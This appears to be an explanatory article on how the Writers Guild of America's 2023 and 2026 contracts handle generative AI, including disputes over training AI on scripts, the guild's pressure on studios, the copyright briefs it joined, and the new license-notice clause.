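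The difference partly reflects the two jobs. A film normally has one director, while a script often passes through several writers, so writers had more to fear from a cheap first draft written by AI. The directors' 2026 contract adds that a director keeps the same creative rights whether a camera or a computer creates the footage. The Directors Guild of America's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarizes this as "footage is footage".

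### Compliance and use since 2023

There is little public evidence on whether companies follow the rules, and most of it comes from the guild. A 2025 account in Written By of the guild's meetings with the studios reported no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material. This is mildly reassuring, but the studios were describing their own conduct, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

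WGA West promises to "strongly enforce" the rules. Its guidance, updated on November 13, 2026, lists court briefs, letters and support for legislation among its actions on AI, but no grievance or arbitration under Article 72. Since the list covers policy work, a contract dispute might not appear there. The guild asks members to report any AI they encounter on a job, including requests to use it. A task force meets monthly to track how AI is affecting members, according to Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*.

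Some of the guild's advice goes beyond Article 72. The guild tells writers to refuse if anyone asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, including on Zoom. A pitch is normally spoken, and the guild considers a transcript equivalent to leaving written material behind for free. Article 72 has no rule about transcription, so a writer who refuses is relying on the guild's long campaign against unpaid work. The guild also advises writers to check a company's policy before loading a script into an outside AI model.

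Some of Hollywood's leaders are planning for wider use of AI. Brower (2026) reported in *Hollywood's Secret AI Plan; Disney's 'Edgy' Tinker Bell Era; DGA v. WGA* that a group of top executives and creatives had been meeting privately to work out how the industry should use it. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute's conservatory, led the group. In August 2026 the group released proposed guidelines called "Human Generative Workflows", which are meant to keep human creativity in control. Brower's report isn't evidence that any studio is generating scripts with AI.

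The loss of writing jobs since the strike isn't good evidence of AI use either. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the guild blamed the losses on an "industry contraction" and did not mention AI as a cause. Studios that make fewer shows need fewer writers whether or not they use AI. AI could still have caused some of the losses, but the fall in total employment doesn't show how many.

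## The dispute over training AI on writers' scripts

The guild demanded a ban on AI training in 2023 but did not get one. The two sides left the question unresolved, and so does the 2026 contract, though it adds a requirement that studios tell the guild about certain licenses.

### Why training was the hardest AI point

Hollywood writers usually can't sue over the use of their scripts to train AI, because the companies own the copyright, as *Written By* acknowledges. Novelists usually own the copyright in their books and so can sue. A studio that trains a model on its own library is using its own property, and if an outside AI company copies that library, the right to sue belongs to the studio. The guild therefore has to find a limit on training in the MBA or in a law other than copyright.

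The guild's best argument rests on separated rights, which Article 16.B of the MBA covers for television. The guild reads that article as letting the writer keep every right the contract doesn't give the company. If the guild is correct, and the right to train an AI system on a script is one of these, the studio never acquired it. But the rules are decades older than generative AI, and the argument doesn't help writers without separated rights, including most who adapt someone else's novel.

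The studios had a commercial reason to resist a ban on training. Slashdot's *Hollywood Studios Can Train AI Models on Writers' Work Under Tentative Deal* (2023) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that executives believed technology companies were already training on film and television scripts. They didn't want to give up the right to train their own tools. A ban in the MBA would have bound the studios but not the AI companies. The worry was reasonable, although a studio that objected to the copying could also have sued.

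### From a ban to a reserved right

The compromise is paragraph F of Article 72, in the Memorandum from WGA (2023). In it, the parties acknowledge that the law on generative AI is uncertain, and "each party is reserving all rights relating thereto" unless Article 72 expressly addresses the matter. For example, the article does not prevent a writer who has kept rights under Article 16.B, or the guild on that writer's behalf, from asserting that using a script to "train, inform, or in any other way develop" an AI system falls within those rights and that no other law permits it.

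When a union demands a ban and then signs a contract without one, the employer can later cite that history as proof that the union gave up the demand. Paragraph F makes that argument much harder to use against the guild.

The reservation of rights doesn't ban training, require a company to pay for it or disclose it, or settle whether the older parts of the MBA already cover it. The guild would still have to bring a case and win. Both sides reserved their rights, so the studios can still argue that they may train on what they own. The guild's public descriptions tend to omit the studios' side. Writers Guild of America West lists only the guild's own right to assert that the MBA or other law prohibits training.

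The example mentions only Article 16.B and therefore covers only television, so a screenwriter has to rely on the general sentence. Even a television writer with separated rights would have to clear both hurdles, and the second probably means defeating a defense of fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

### Did the studios keep the right to train?

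News reports conflicted over whether the deal allowed studios to train AI on writers' work. Reuters' *Hollywood studios can train AI models on writers' work under tentative deal* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the studios were expected to "retain the right" to do so. Axios' *Hollywood writers' contract deal includes historic AI rules* (2023) originally said the deal prohibited such training, but Axios later corrected it.

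In The Ankler's *‘We Didn’t Anticipate the Groundswell of Support’*, an interview from the end of the strike, Conover said some outlets had "inaccurately reported" that studios had the right to train AI on writers' scripts. He said both sides had reserved their rights, which made training "a site of future battle". He told TheWrap that "the companies do not have a blanket right to train" and that the companies' lawyers had disagreed among themselves about the clause.

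Conover was right that the contract doesn't grant the studios a right to train. But the owner of a script doesn't need the union to grant that right, because Article 72 doesn't prohibit training. Perkins Coie also concludes that the agreement doesn't address training and "merely reserves" the right to object. A studio could have started training on its library the day after ratification, and the guild would have had to act to stop it. So the Reuters version gives a better idea of what studios could do in practice, while Conover's is closer to the text. His word "blanket" is defensible because writers with separated rights in television have a real argument, though an arbitrator or judge might not accept it.

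Conover also told TheWrap that the guild could take the more modest step of objecting "to any particular uses that might come from the training". In his example for The Ankler, a company fed in all the scripts and began selling bad novels on Amazon, and the guild could then "go take a look at what that is". The clause is broader, covering the training itself as well as the products. Conover added that it was "completely unclear" whether the technology would be useful for anything. On that view, putting off the question of training seems to carry little risk. The delay looks more harmful if scripts turn out to be valuable training data, because companies can train on them for years before the guild gets a ruling.

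### The guild presses the studios to sue

The guild first used its theory publicly against outside AI companies, treating the studios as responsible for protecting the scripts but reluctant to do so. In November 2024, The Atlantic reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others had trained models on dialogue from OpenSubtitles, a website of film and television subtitles. The data set reportedly included writing from every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016, at least 616 episodes of *The Simpsons* and all of *The Wire*.

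On December 11, the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, among them Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. The letter accused the studios of having "done nothing to stop this theft", as Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024) reported. The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism* has the full text, which sets out the legal argument in three steps:

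- Writers with separated rights under Article 16.B keep all other rights in their work, including the right to use it to train AI.
- Under Article 50 of the MBA, the studios hold those reserved rights "in trust" for the writers.
- A trustee has a duty to protect what it holds, so the studios must act against companies that train on the work without permission.

The first step of the argument is the weak one. Paragraph F had only allowed the guild to assert that training was among the reserved rights, but in the letter the guild treated that assertion as settled. The argument also implies that a studio can't freely train on a script, since the right to train would belong to the writer and the studio would only hold it in trust. The guild didn't press this point in the letter, perhaps because it wanted the studios as allies.

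Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it that September. The letter probably did not prompt these lawsuits. The studios had their own reasons to sue, and their complaints centered on pictures of famous characters they clearly own rather than on writers' dialogue.

Disney also made a deal with OpenAI, announced in December 2025. According to Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI*, the three-year license was to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney said the agreement barred training on its material. The guild still objected, arguing that AI companies had already trained on films and series its members wrote. It arranged to meet Disney about the use of writers' work in the videos. It also praised Disney for sending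 Google a cease-and-desist letter over alleged copyright infringement.

### The court briefs

In November 2025 the guild also joined a brief in a lawsuit between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence, a legal-research company. The brief defended a district court's decision that Ross's training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use.

In the larger case, The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Writers Guild joined two briefs in late October 2026. According to Fischer (2026), in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*, it filed one with the unions for actors and musicians, which together with the guild represent more than 250,000 workers. In that brief, quoted by Phillips (2026) in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*, the unions argued that unlicensed training harms "the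 countless professionals behind the work" as well as the companies that own it.

Whether the training is fair use is still undecided. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, to rule without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers answer that training is unlicensed copying to build competing products. Midjourney and other companies back OpenAI. The Justice Department also supported OpenAI's fair-use argument on September 1 (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*).

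A win for the publishers would help the guild's members only indirectly. AI companies would need permission to train, but for most scripts they would need it from the studios, which could sell it and keep the money unless the MBA entitled writers to a share.

### What paragraph G.2 requires

The 2026 contract deals with that kind of sale for the first time. It leaves paragraph F unchanged and adds a second part to paragraph G, the one on twice-yearly meetings. Under G.2, in the Memorandum from WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it grants a license that meets all these conditions:

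- The license goes to a third party that isn't affiliated with the company.
- It provides for compensation to the company.
- It covers the use of literary material under the contract to train a generative AI system.
- The system is "public-facing" and "commercially available", and the purpose is to create new outputs.

The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. The table shows how these conditions apply in three cases.

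| What the studio does | Must it notify the guild? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells an outside AI company a license to train its public chatbot on scripts | Yes | The license meets every condition |
| Trains its own model on scripts for internal use | No | There is no license or third party, and the public can't use the model |
| Lets an outside AI company train on scripts without payment | No | The company receives no compensation |

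Even in the first case, the guild gets very little. If a studio licensed 1,000 scripts for $10 million, it would have to send a notice, but G.2 sets no deadline. The duty applies when a company "grants" a license, so the guild might learn of the deal only after it is signed. The studio would have to attend a meeting if the guild asked for one, but it could comply by explaining there that the writers will receive nothing. The Writers Guild of America describes the subject of the meeting as "any remuneration for writers", but the contract doesn't specify whose remuneration and doesn't require any.

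The second case may be the most important for writers, since a studio's own model could produce the cheap first drafts they feared in 2023. The guild can ask about such a model at the twice-yearly meetings. A studio that hires an outside developer might not have to notify the guild either, because a model built only for the studio's own use isn't public-facing. In 2024, Lionsgate made an agreement with Runway, an AI video company, for a custom model trained on the studio's film and television library. Affiliates are also exempt, so Amazon MGM Studios could license scripts to Amazon, which develops AI models, without telling the guild.

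The third case is less clear than it appears in the table, because G.2 doesn't define compensation. A studio might hand over scripts in return for free or discounted AI tools. The guild would have a good argument that the tools are compensation, but the studio could reply that the license itself provides for no payment.

It is also unclear which works G.2 covers. The guild's summary includes licenses for "the produced projects based on those scripts", meaning the finished films and episodes, but the contract mentions only "literary material", its term for writing. A studio that licensed its films to train a video generator could argue that it had licensed no scripts. The guild would answer that a film contains its script. That is sensible, but the contract would have been stronger with the summary's wording.

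Older scripts raise a similar problem. G.2 applies to literary material "covered by this Agreement", but an earlier paragraph of Article 72 refers to "this or any prior MBA". A studio could argue from this difference in wording that G.2 covers only scripts written under the 2026 contract. That reading would exclude nearly all of the library an AI company would want to buy.

G.2 might give the studios a new argument about paragraph F, which reserves rights only where Article 72 doesn't expressly address the matter. A studio could now contend that Article 72 does address training licenses, and that the guild's only remedy is a notice and a meeting. The guild has the stronger argument, since G.2 regulates notice and doesn't authorize any license, and F still names training as something writers may contest. But a contract that describes studios selling training licenses fits awkwardly with the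 guild's claim that some of those rights belong to writers.

### A small gain on a longer contract

The guild had wanted much more. It sought a ban on such training in 2023, and its 2024 letter claimed that writers with separated rights owned the right to train. Before the 2026 talks, Rogers, by then a co-chair of WGA West's AI committee, told Written By that the union had spent years fighting to give writers "a share in the value of their work". G.2 gives writers no share, but it may help the guild ask for one, because the guild can make a more specific demand if it knows what studios are charging for scripts.

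The guild put much of its effort into health coverage instead. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiating committee, which no longer included Conover, accepted a four-year term to get higher contributions to the health fund. The guild expects $280 million in new money from the companies. Health coverage may well have been the right priority for members who were short of work, but the rules on training will stay the same until May 2030 unless the guild wins a case or the companies agree to reopen the subject.

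In 2023, Conover predicted that the guild would return in three years and "widen that opening", referring to the new bonus for successful streaming shows. The 2026 contract did so, raising the bonus from 50% to 75% of the relevant residual for projects released from January 2027. On AI, he promised only that the guild would examine future uses and object to them in bargaining or through arbitration. The 2026 contract also expanded the AI terms, but by much less than the bonus. Studios that sell scripts as training data must now tell the guild in some cases, but they still don't have to pay the writers.
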